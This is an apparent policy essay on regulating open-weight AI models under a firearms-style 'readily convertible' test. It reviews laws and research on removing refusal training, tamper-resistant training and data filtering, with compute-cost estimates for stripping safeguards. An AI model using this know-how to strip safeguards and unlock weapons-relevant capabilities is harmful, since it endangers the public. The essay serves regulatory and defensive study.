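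That exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the advanced capabilities that create this risk, and the European Commission can also designate other models. Developers of such models, open or closed, must test them, including by trying to break their safeguards, and must assess and reduce the risks. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but do not impose duties, lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that affect systemic risk. It would be hard for an open-weight developer to assess risk honestly without considering this factor.

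The Act therefore treats easy removal as one consideration in assessing models it already covers, not as a test for which models to cover. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice has a similar emphasis. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release, and encourages them to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that use the model.

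Under the Commission's 2025 guidance, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its new provider, with duties of their own, only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This is a reasonable way to identify companies that have practically built a new model, but it is useless for identifying unsafe models. Removing a model's refusals takes a minute share of the original computing power, while a much larger modification might only improve its Finnish.

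### Britain: "made or adapted"

Crime and policing legislation that the British government introduced in 2025 makes it an offense to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool for generating sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition depends on whether someone made or adapted the tool for that purpose.

This resembles the "designed to" part of the American gun definitions more than the conversion clause. Suppose a company publishes a general image model, and someone else fine-tunes it to produce abuse images. Making the altered copy is illegal, as is the copy itself, but the original is legal no matter how easy it was to alter. The company can tell from its own conduct whether it has broken the law. The drawback is that the offense applies only after someone has adapted a model, and the police have to find that person.

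The unsafe version is unusually easy to identify here because the images are themselves illegal, so a single output can prove what the tool does. That also made testing hard, because a developer that checked whether its model could produce such images risked committing a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorized testers check. Testing for weapons knowledge would be less of a legal problem but more of a scientific one, since an expert has to judge whether the model's answer would work.

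### The bills before Congress

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful models. These laws focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. California's law, SB 53, defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, but leaves out the model derivatives that SB 1047 also covered.

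The leading federal proposal of the summer, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also starts from 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification by the developer. It was introduced on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Coverage does not depend on how easily someone else could modify the model, and the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) contains no such test either.

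The bill lets the new Commerce Department official in charge raise the threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, the official could not lower the threshold to cover them. The bill would not cover an open-weight model just under the threshold, even if an amateur could strip its safeguards in minutes.

For models above the line, the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had offered a model only through an app would then have to publish a new report on the model's capabilities and risks before or when it released the weights. The bill sensibly treats releasing the weights as a change in the risk, but it doesn't require the company to test an altered copy.

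The bill's definition of catastrophic risk might still cover altered copies of a model. It applies to a "foreseeable and material" risk that the developer's release of the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One kind of incident is giving someone help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The bill also defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify. Since developers know that users remove safeguards, a regulator could argue that harm from altered copies is foreseeable. A developer could answer that the person who altered the model caused the harm. The bill doesn't settle this question, whereas SB 1047 did by naming derivatives.

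Another of its definitions fits closed models better than open ones. A developer must report unauthorized modification of its model's weights as a safety incident. If the developer publishes the weights under a license that lets anyone change them, removing the safeguards is arguably authorized, so the developer might never have to report the event that matters most under a conversion standard.

An earlier draft federal framework, from June, treated open models more cautiously. It would have commissioned cybersecurity studies and reports on them, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

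Congress had stronger proposals by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, a bipartisan draft called the SAFE AI Act, and the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3 (Schiff press release, Targeted News Service). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding standards.

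Hashim and colleagues focus their comparison on who tests the models and who can stop a release, and they mention no separate rule for open weights or for models that users can easily modify. A conversion test could still be included in the standards that regulators would write under the SAFE AI Act, or in the conditions for approval under the MONITOR Act. Approval before release would at least come while the government can still affect what the public gets. But if evaluators tested an open-weight model only with its refusal training in place, they could approve a model like the largest Llama because it scored 3 percent, and users could soon have a version that scores 80 percent.

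## What does it cost to remove an open model's safeguards?

Once a regulator has defined the unsafe version of a model, it needs to know how much work is needed to convert the published model into that version. ATF's experts measured the work of converting guns in minutes or hours of labor. AI researchers usually count fine-tuning steps, which are small adjustments to the model's weights, and tokens, which are the word fragments a model reads. Some also report processor time. Hardly any report how long a person spent on the work, which is the first thing a court would ask about in a firearms case.

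### Refusal training

The official assessments of 2026 broadly agree that refusal training is easy to remove. Bengio and colleagues found that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. They expect many users to lack the skill or motive to do it and worry mainly about determined attackers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a little more guarded. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), it explains that protections added after training can often be undone at low cost, but that the effort "varies and is not always clear".

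In *TamperBench*, the broadest test so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights to nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 variations of each kind. An automated judge scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were specific and convincing. For every model, at least one kind of tampering pushed the score above 0.74. Among models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defenses, each model's highest score was between 0.86 and 0.90.

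Hossain and colleagues counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the results would have been misleading. When the researchers tried only to make one model as compliant as possible, its accuracy on the general test fell from 59 to 18 percent. It would agree to almost anything but was much less able to help. The other results show that an attacker can remove safeguards without this much damage, which fits the safety gap study's findings.

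The scores are good evidence that the safeguards are gone. They only weakly support the claim that the altered models are dangerous, because the judge did not check whether the answers were correct. Hossain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless material weakened refusals, though less than deliberate tampering did.

Refusal training does not seem to be harder to remove from larger models. In a smaller trial, a model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for an 8-billion-weight model from the same family, and a model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-weight relative under the same kind of attack. The researchers tried only one or two kinds of tampering on the large models and call these results preliminary.

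*Deep Ignorance* reviewed earlier studies and found that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer were consistently enough to undo safeguards added after training. This takes negligible computing power, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

Some closed models' safeguards are also cheap to bypass. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, tested four leading models without altering them. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each bypassed for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. Unlike developers of open-weight models, though, developers of closed models can still fix a weakness for every user.

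### Training meant to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. TAR, a well-known attempt from 2024, simulated tampering during training so that the model would learn to keep its safeguards under a real attack. Developers often reported that such defenses held for thousands or even tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other people tested them, the best held for only several hundred, according to a 2025 review that Hossain and colleagues cite.

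Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama that TAR's developers had published. It did somewhat better than the undefended model, with a worst score 0.12 lower. But even before any attack, its accuracy on the general test was only about 18 percent, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Some of this loss came from answers that weren't in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers. Few developers would accept such a large loss of accuracy for a modest gain in safety.

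The researchers then built their own versions of seven published defenses and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two looked promising against a deliberately weakened attack after the researchers tuned them for it. On one model, a defense called Booster cut the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the same kind of attack raised the score to at least 0.82 on every model with either defense. A developer who ran only the weak test could have believed in good faith that the problem was solved.

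A safeguard that withstands one kind of attack can fail against another, so the measured cost of removing it is only an upper bound on the real cost. A regulator can therefore use a test to show that a safeguard is easy to remove, but not that it is hard to remove. Any credit the law gives developers for durable safeguards has to be provisional, because somebody may later find a cheaper way to remove them.

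### Models that never learned the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI worked with AISI and the University of Oxford to test a different approach, filtering pretraining data.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and the same design, on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on all of the text. For another, a filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list related to dangerous biology, which was about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 percent in a shorter final phase. A third model got a milder filter in the final phase, where a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The checking used less than 1 percent as much computing power as the training, so it is no great obstacle for a developer that is already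 training a model.

The researchers used harmless biology questions, like those in the safety gap study, to test what the models knew. A model could score 46 percent on the standard test of this kind just by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that other AI models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge.

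For comparison, the researchers protected copies of the unfiltered model with "circuit breaking", a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material it has already learned. Before tampering, filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally well, so a regulator who tested only the released versions would have had little reason to prefer either.

The difference appeared when the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the models on general text unrelated to biological threats, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge. A business that adapts a filtered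 model to its own work is therefore unlikely to produce an unsafe version by accident.

### What the filter did not stop

A filtered model can still use information it is given. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions on biological threats and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models answered well with the passages, though they had done badly without them. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passages, so combining it with filtering works better than either defense alone. But no combination resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

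The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage can also read it without the model's help. This is a fair reply when the answer is a single fact in one document, but it is less reassuring if a more capable model could connect many documents that the person would struggle to understand.

Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of harm. Earlier groups that filtered toxic text out of training data found that their models sometimes became easier to manipulate into bad behavior. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this is because abuse takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text, whereas technical facts about pathogens appear in a small share of documents. If that is right, filtering suits a law about biological weapons much better than one about harassment.

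The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. This did not reliably help, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

### Is 10,000 steps a lot?

The researchers themselves wrote that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps already has the processors, code and skill to run a few thousand more at little extra cost. The researchers' attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of one such attack at under $100, if the attacker already has the right data.

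That condition may account for most of the real cost. The text used in the attacks came from a collection of about 24,000 documents that other researchers had assembled as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Building that collection, along with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help to gather good data, and that a dataset of real weapons knowledge could be much harder to put together. But it acknowledges that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset relates to how much a model learns from it.

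Good data is therefore like the scarce parts in the museum case, except that people can copy it. The first person to assemble a dataset may spend a lot of money, but can then share it with others for free.

The experiment has other limits. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions on the standard test, so their models are weaker than other open models of the same size. They also didn't train these models as chatbots. The study covers only biology, and it measures how well the models answer test questions rather than how much they help with a real task.

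### The same safeguard in a specialized model

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, ran a similar experiment on protein language models in October 2026. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually publish the weights. Several have left viral data out of training as a precaution, and according to AISI, developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify open release.

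The researchers trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. As intended, the larger filtered models got worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and stayed about as good with all other proteins. But most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some other families.

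Then the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had left out. Performance on viral proteins returned to the level of the unfiltered models. The largest model cost the most to fine-tune, at $47 to $79 for 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor. The full fine-tuning run used about 1.3 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the tokens used in the original training. It also made the models slightly worse with non-viral proteins, but this loss was tiny compared with the gain on viral proteins.

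| | Protein models | *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|
| Largest filtered model | 3 billion weights | 6.9 billion weights |
| What the filter removed | Sequences of viral proteins | Text related to biological threats |
| Data used in the attack | The removed sequences | A research collection of about 24,000 documents |
| Result | Lost performance restored for about $80 or less | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps |

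The results differ partly because the tests were different. Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model on exactly the kind of data it had missed, and measured when it caught up with an unfiltered model on the same measure. Protein sequences are already collected in databases, whereas someone who wants to teach a chatbot about weapons has to find, select and check documents. Filtering therefore seems to give little protection when the missing data is easy to get, even if the developer removed it thoroughly.

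The cost of recovery rose with model size. The model with 3 billion weights needed roughly three to six times as much computing as the one with 650 million, and the smallest models recovered almost at once. This is mildly encouraging for developers of large models. But even a hundredfold increase from $80 would bring the cost to $8,000, which a small company or a determined individual could afford.

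### Missing knowledge, or slow learning?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) argues that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* may have resisted tampering because of how their weights happened to be arranged, rather than, as one might naturally assume, because they had more to learn.

Their argument starts from the fact that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs. For example, a model that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same answers as one that multiplies by 1 and then by 6. But fine-tuning adjusts the individual weights, so one model can learn faster than the other. How fast a model learns is therefore not a reliable guide to what knowledge it contains.

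Rosati and colleagues formalize this using mutual information, a measure of how much can be inferred about one thing from another. If a developer leaves a dataset out of training entirely, the mutual information between that dataset and the weights can be zero, meaning that nothing about the dataset can be inferred from the weights. The researchers prove that zero mutual information doesn't guarantee slow recovery of an unwanted ability by constructing an artificial model that meets this condition and recovers the ability in a single step.

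They also show that the order of training matters. Suppose a model consists of a single number that starts at 0. A harmful example moves it halfway to 1, and each safe example moves it halfway back to 0. If the harmful example comes last, the number ends at 0.5. If three safe examples follow, it ends at 0.0625. Both results are positive, which is enough to identify the harmful example, so they contain the same information about it. If an attacker then trains on the harmful example again, each update halves the remaining distance to 1, and getting within 0.1 of 1 takes three updates from 0.5 but four from 0.0625. The safe examples slow recovery without removing that information.

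Toy models and artificial constructions can disprove a guarantee, but they provide little evidence about how real models behave. A test on the *Deep Ignorance* models is therefore more important. Rosati and colleagues rearranged the models' weights with little computation, without extra training and without changing the models' answers. They then fine-tuned each model for 293 updates on biology questions and tested it on those questions and on new ones.

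| Model | Correct on the questions it trained on | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rearranged to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rearranged to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rearranging the filtered model's weights let it learn its training questions as well as the unfiltered one. Rearranging the unfiltered model's weights made it look resistant to tampering, even though it had been trained on all the dangerous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance after accounting for how the weights are arranged.

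That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the results support. On new questions, which are a better sign of real knowledge, the rearranged filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered original. The researchers ran each test only three times and the results varied by several points, so the gap could be due to chance or to the missing knowledge. They also adjusted only the filtered model to learn quickly, so the comparison does not show how far apart the two would be if an attacker adjusted both. The 293 updates are also a small fraction of the 10,000 steps in the original study.

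The paper convincingly makes a narrower point, that slow recovery does not prove that knowledge is missing, and that the filtered models' measured resistance depended partly on which attacks the original researchers chose. *Deep Ignorance* had warned that different tampering might draw more knowledge out of the models than its own attacks did. The finding that the filtered models knew less when released still stands, but how long they stay that way is disputed, and the evidence that it lasts is weaker than it looked in 2025. Maiwald and colleagues, writing in the same month, still rated strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far.

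To establish that a safeguard is hard to undo, regulators need results from attacks on the model. Evidence that the developer filtered its data carefully, or even that the excluded documents left no trace in the weights, would not be enough.

### The largest models, and other gaps

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. The filtered text models had 6.9 billion weights, the largest model in *TamperBench* had 70 billion, and the largest Llama in the safety gap study had less than half a trillion. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has about a trillion.

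A model's size could raise or lower the cost of removing its safeguards. A larger model needs more processors for every step of fine-tuning, so an attacker who can alter a small one on a home computer may have to rent equipment for a big one. But larger models may learn from fewer examples. Maiwald and colleagues found that bigger protein models needed a larger share of their original training to recover from filtering, while an earlier study of text models found the opposite. These results are too limited for a regulator to safely estimate the removal cost for a trillion-weight model from tests on one a hundredth of the size.

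Governments have begun to test the largest open models, but mostly for what they can do. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused on hacking ability, as its title indicates. Such tests are essential for deciding whether a model has a hazardous capability, but they don't measure the cost of removing any safeguards it has.

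A developer can run a tougher test before release by trying to make its own model as dangerous as possible. OpenAI did this with its open-weight model gpt-oss, as described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025). It fine-tuned one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser and another on hacking challenges. The altered versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level for biology.

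This approach partly avoids the problem of measuring cost. If a well-equipped company tries hard and cannot produce a hazardous capability, it matters much less whether a hobbyist can remove the refusals in an afternoon. But OpenAI was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the answer. The result also applies only to one model at one time, and better data or techniques could change it.

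For a "readily convertible" standard, the biggest gap in the evidence is probably how much effort a person needs. The experiments come from specialists who already had the equipment and knew what to try. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack, and a newcomer might need more or might copy someone else's settings. Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may not be able to fine-tune a language model. None of these studies includes an equivalent of ATF's test with a first-time kit builder, such as a trial that times ordinary computer users as they try to remove a model's safeguards and then checks what the altered model can do.

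## How would released models score under a "readily convertible" test?

Without a timed trial of ordinary users, a regulator can't yet apply ATF's eight factors to a model as a court would apply them to a gun. But the published experiments provide enough information about computing and data to make a rough attempt and see which factors would decide the result.

### The eight factors, translated

| Factor | What to measure for a model | Unit | Where the translation fails |
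|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Hands-on work and, separately, computer time | Hours | A computer can run unattended overnight, so the two totals may be far apart |
| Ease | How often people who try it succeed | Share of attempts | Someone can turn the whole job into a free program, after which nearly everyone succeeds |
| Expertise | The least training with which a person succeeds | Years of study or work | A good guide can replace much of the training |
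| Equipment | Processors and memory | Number and type of chips | People rent chips by the hour, so equipment becomes an expense |
| Parts availability | Whether the necessary data is public | Price, and days to obtain it | One person can publish a dataset for everyone |
| Expense | Computing, data and paid help | Dollars | Prices change from month to month |
| Scope | How much further training the model needs | Share of the original training | A tiny share can be enough to remove nearly all refusals |
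| Feasibility | General ability that the model loses | Points on a standard test | A ruined copy costs almost nothing to replace |

Equipment is a much smaller barrier to converting models than to converting guns. Converting the museum rifle required a $65,000 workshop, which few people could borrow. Dombrowski and colleagues report that one machine with eight H100s is enough to alter a model with up to about 300 billion weights. The H100 is an Nvidia processor that companies commonly rent for AI work. In mid-October 2026, it cost $2.74 an hour in completed rentals, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, the eight-chip machine costs about $22 an hour.

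Feasibility also matters less for models than for guns. A gunsmith who ruined the barrel of a rare rifle could not get it back, and that risk helped the museum win. Someone who ruins a copy of a model still has the original file and can start again, losing only time and computing.

### A model with refusal training only

Suppose a developer publishes a capable model with 70 billion weights and no safeguard except refusal training. Dombrowski and colleagues used only 51 examples to remove the refusals of models up to this size and beyond. The usual estimate of the computing needed to train a model is

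operations = 6 × weights × tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. With a generous allowance of half a million tokens for so few examples, the total is about 2 × 10^17 operations. An H100 can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so the job would take about nine minutes and cost 40 cents.

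A model this large doesn't fit on one chip, so the person would have to rent several. They would probably also make mistakes, but even a full day on the eight-chip machine would cost only a little over $500.

The other measurable factors also favor calling this model readily convertible. The data is trivial to obtain, the extra training is a tiny fraction of the original training, and the model keeps nearly all its knowledge. Similarly, when OpenAI trained gpt-oss further, the model's refusals of unsafe requests fell close to zero without any loss of general ability. Only expertise has not been properly measured. Even if the work required a specialist, the case would resemble the machine gun cases the government won, in which a gunsmith did the conversion in a few hours.

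### A model with filtered pretraining data

The filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* is the best available example because the paper reports the size of both the model and the attack. The model has 6.9 billion weights, and the longest attack used about 300 million tokens.

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

One H100 would need about 8.6 hours for this. That costs $24 at the price of completed rentals and $30 at the advertised price.

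The real attacks may have been less efficient. The researchers report 17 hours on two H200s, a newer chip with more memory, but don't specify whether this covers one of their four adversarial fine-tuning runs or all of them. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, a post for a chip-rental company, lists the H200 at $3.62 an hour. At that price, the reported time cost $123 in total and a single run cost between $31 and $123, so the simple estimate is about the right size.

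The attack on the filtered model would cost about $125 or less in computing. Because the model largely withstood it, this figure is a level of attack the safeguard is known to survive, not the price of converting the model. Filtering's tenfold advantage over other safeguards is still small in dollar terms. An attack that needed a hundred times as much computing would cost at most about $12,000. The developer's own filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost roughly $7,900 at October's price.

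The data costs far more than the computing. The research collection used in the attacks, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to build, over 1,600 times the highest estimate for the computing. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the fine-tuning data alone would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

| What the regulator counts | Cost of attacking the filtered model | Readily convertible? |
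|---|---|---|
| Computing only | About $25 to $125, or up to $12,000 for an attack 100 times larger | Yes, if the attack works |
| Computing and a dataset that someone else has published | The same, plus the time to get the data | Yes, if the attack works |
| Computing and a dataset built from nothing | Tens of thousands of dollars to more than $200,000, plus expert help | Probably not |

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on whether the regulator counts data and expertise. ATF's factors include both, but gun cases suggest counting what a part costs to obtain rather than to make. In *Catanzaro*, the parts for the broken shotgun cost under $15 because the old stock was on sale, and nobody asked what Smith & Wesson would have spent to remake them.

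On that approach, the $200,000 matters only while the data is private. Researchers can already get the collection in this experiment by registering and applying for it. A collection of real weapons knowledge would probably be harder to get. An attacker would need to know enough biology to tell good documents from bad ones in order to build one, and someone who knows that much needs the model less. Such a conversion most helps people who later get the altered model without doing any of this work.

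The *Deep Ignorance* models would not be classified as readily convertible anyway, because even the unfiltered one is too weak to have much hazardous capability. The calculation matters for a stronger model with the same safeguard.

### A model with no safeguards

Some developers publish a model without any refusal training or filtering. Its removal cost is zero, since there is nothing to remove.

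A rule that covered only "convertible" models could miss a model released without safeguards, so a developer could escape the rule by leaving them out. The GCA avoids this problem by also covering weapons that "will" fire as sold, and a rule for models would need a similar clause.

A model fails the test only if its converted version has a hazardous capability. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model has no safeguards but would still pass because it lacks such a capability. A powerful model with no safeguards would fail immediately.

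If a powerful model would fail the test with or without refusal training, its developer gains nothing under the rule by adding that training. But refusals stop casual users, who far outnumber the people who alter models. A regulator would therefore need to give developers another reason to keep refusals, such as a lighter duty for models that refuse by default.

### One conversion, many copies

The biggest difference between guns and models is in what happens after the first conversion. Let F be the cost of that conversion, n the number of people who end up using the altered model, and d the cost of copying it. The average cost per user is

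F/n + d

If the first conversion costs $200,000 and 10,000 people use the result, the average is $20 per person plus the small cost of a download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives file sizes of about 61 gigabytes for the larger model and 13 for the smaller. On a 100-megabit home connection, the larger takes about an hour and a half to download and the smaller less than 20 minutes.

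Guns, by contrast, have to be converted one at a time, even if a gunsmith shares instructions and designs. If the Thompson submachine gun in *Smith* took eight hours to convert, a thousand of them would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

The average is also slightly misleading, because users don't split F. The first person pays all of it, and everyone else pays only d. So the important question is whether anyone who can afford F will do the work and publish the result.

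Suppose m people are able to convert a model, and each independently has a probability p of doing so and sharing it. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If 300 people are able to remove a model's safeguards and each has a 1 percent chance of publishing the result, the chance that at least one does is about 95 percent. With five such people, it is about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the cost of removal matters even though copying is nearly free. A higher cost reduces the number of people who can make the first copy, but it doesn't hinder later users once that copy is public.

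The regulator should set the test by the ability of the people likely to convert a model and share it. Britain's standard of an amateur with household tools doesn't fit, because an amateur who can't convert a model can download one that an expert converted in a day.

However, hosting sites can remove altered copies, and some users will never find them. A government or criminal group that pays for a conversion may also keep it private. In that case F is the whole cost, and the comparison with an expensive machine gun fits better.

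### Removal costs after release

A model's removal cost can change after release, most visibly because chip prices rise and fall. EconoTimes reports that the price of completed H100 rentals fell 1.8 percent in the week before October 16 but was 4.6 percent higher than a month earlier. A few weeks later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A regulator could avoid some of this variation by setting the computing limit in operations or chip-hours.

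Such changes matter little compared with new data or a new method. If someone publishes a good dataset or a better fine-tuning method, the cost of converting a filtered model could drop overnight from tens of thousands of dollars to the price of computing.

A released model can become easier to convert over time, as Glock's pistols did when people learned to print switches at home. Glock could change the pistols it had yet to sell, and a model developer can improve its next release, but every copy of the old model keeps its original safeguards. A finding that a model is hard to convert is therefore partly a prediction about what conversion methods other people will publish.

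### OpenAI's test of its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI carried out the closest thing to a conversion test that a developer has published. Developers usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests instead. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models after removing the safeguards.

OpenAI imagined a skilled attacker who had strong training systems, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Its staff then acted as this attacker, using gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion weights. They made one version that no longer refused harmful requests, then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

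They compared the results with o3 and with three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They wanted to know whether any altered version reached the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats.

On long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version scored above the expert baseline of about 20 percent. A regulator who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated what the model could do once altered.

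The altered model was weaker at practical laboratory work. OpenAI asked scientists to write down procedures they had used and to introduce errors for the models to find. None of the models reached 36.4 percent, the 80th-percentile expert score that OpenAI used as a sign of High capability. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and lost on the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests and found the two models about equal on average.

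The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and further training for hacking barely improved its results. No model could complete any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges.

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data, cutting several biology-related datasets by about half. It had not done this for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that a regulator shouldn't give credit for filtering without testing whether it worked.

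OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. The company also invited comments from SecureBio, the testing organization METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. It rejected, for example, a recommendation to drop a test on fixing published laboratory procedures from its criteria. Dropping the test would probably not have changed the result, even though gpt-oss did poorly on it, because the model also fell short on the unpublished procedures.

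The study has weaknesses, several of which OpenAI lists. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and nobody tried putting the filtered documents back. The open-weight competitors also did not get this training, so their worst cases could be worse than their scores suggest.

### A workable test

OpenAI's attacker has too many resources for a test of ready conversion. At October's price, $1 million buys about 365,000 hours on an H100. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $5.8 million at that price. An attacker with a budget near the top of the seven-figure range could have paid for as much computing as the original training used.

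Testing a model against a powerful attacker is still useful as a first stage, because the regulator can stop there if a well-funded team fails to produce a hazardous capability. If the team succeeds, the regulator knows that conversion is possible but not whether it is easy, so a second stage would measure how much money and effort it takes.

| Element | OpenAI's study | A possible test for classification |
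|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Expert staff with OpenAI's own training system | A skilled hobbyist who shares altered models, using anything public |
| Budget | Seven figures for computing | $10,000 for computing, data and help, and four weeks of work |
| End state | High capability in biology or hacking | A fixed level of extra help to novices, judged on confidential tasks |
| Tester | OpenAI, with outside comments | A government institute or approved laboratory |
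| Margin | None as a multiple of cost | Ten times the budget |

The $10,000 budget is a policy choice. A determined individual could raise that much, and it is far more than the computing cost of removing refusals. The budget has to include data, with public datasets counted at what they cost to obtain. Otherwise the test would treat models trained on well-filtered data like models that have only refusal training.

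Comparing each new model with those already available can miss a gradual increase in danger. OpenAI gave extra weight to that comparison and found that gpt-oss added little to the open-weight models of the day, but it also warned that a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level. A fixed end state avoids this problem because the regulator could compare every model with what people could do using ordinary search and reference works on a set date.

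An independent tester would remove the conflict of interest in OpenAI's study, though it would need the weights before release. British and American testers had such access to Kimi K3 in July 2026, so this is practical. Data is a harder problem, because a tester might have to build a dataset of weapons knowledge to find out what one costs, and building it would be dangerous. The tester could instead use a harmless subject with equally scarce documents, but the answer would be less certain.

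The margin allows for attacks that the tester hasn't thought of. Several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer undid earlier safeguards meant to resist tampering, so a wide margin is sensible. The factor of ten, like the budget, is a judgment. In practice, the tester would give an expert team $100,000 and treat the model as readily convertible if the team succeeded.

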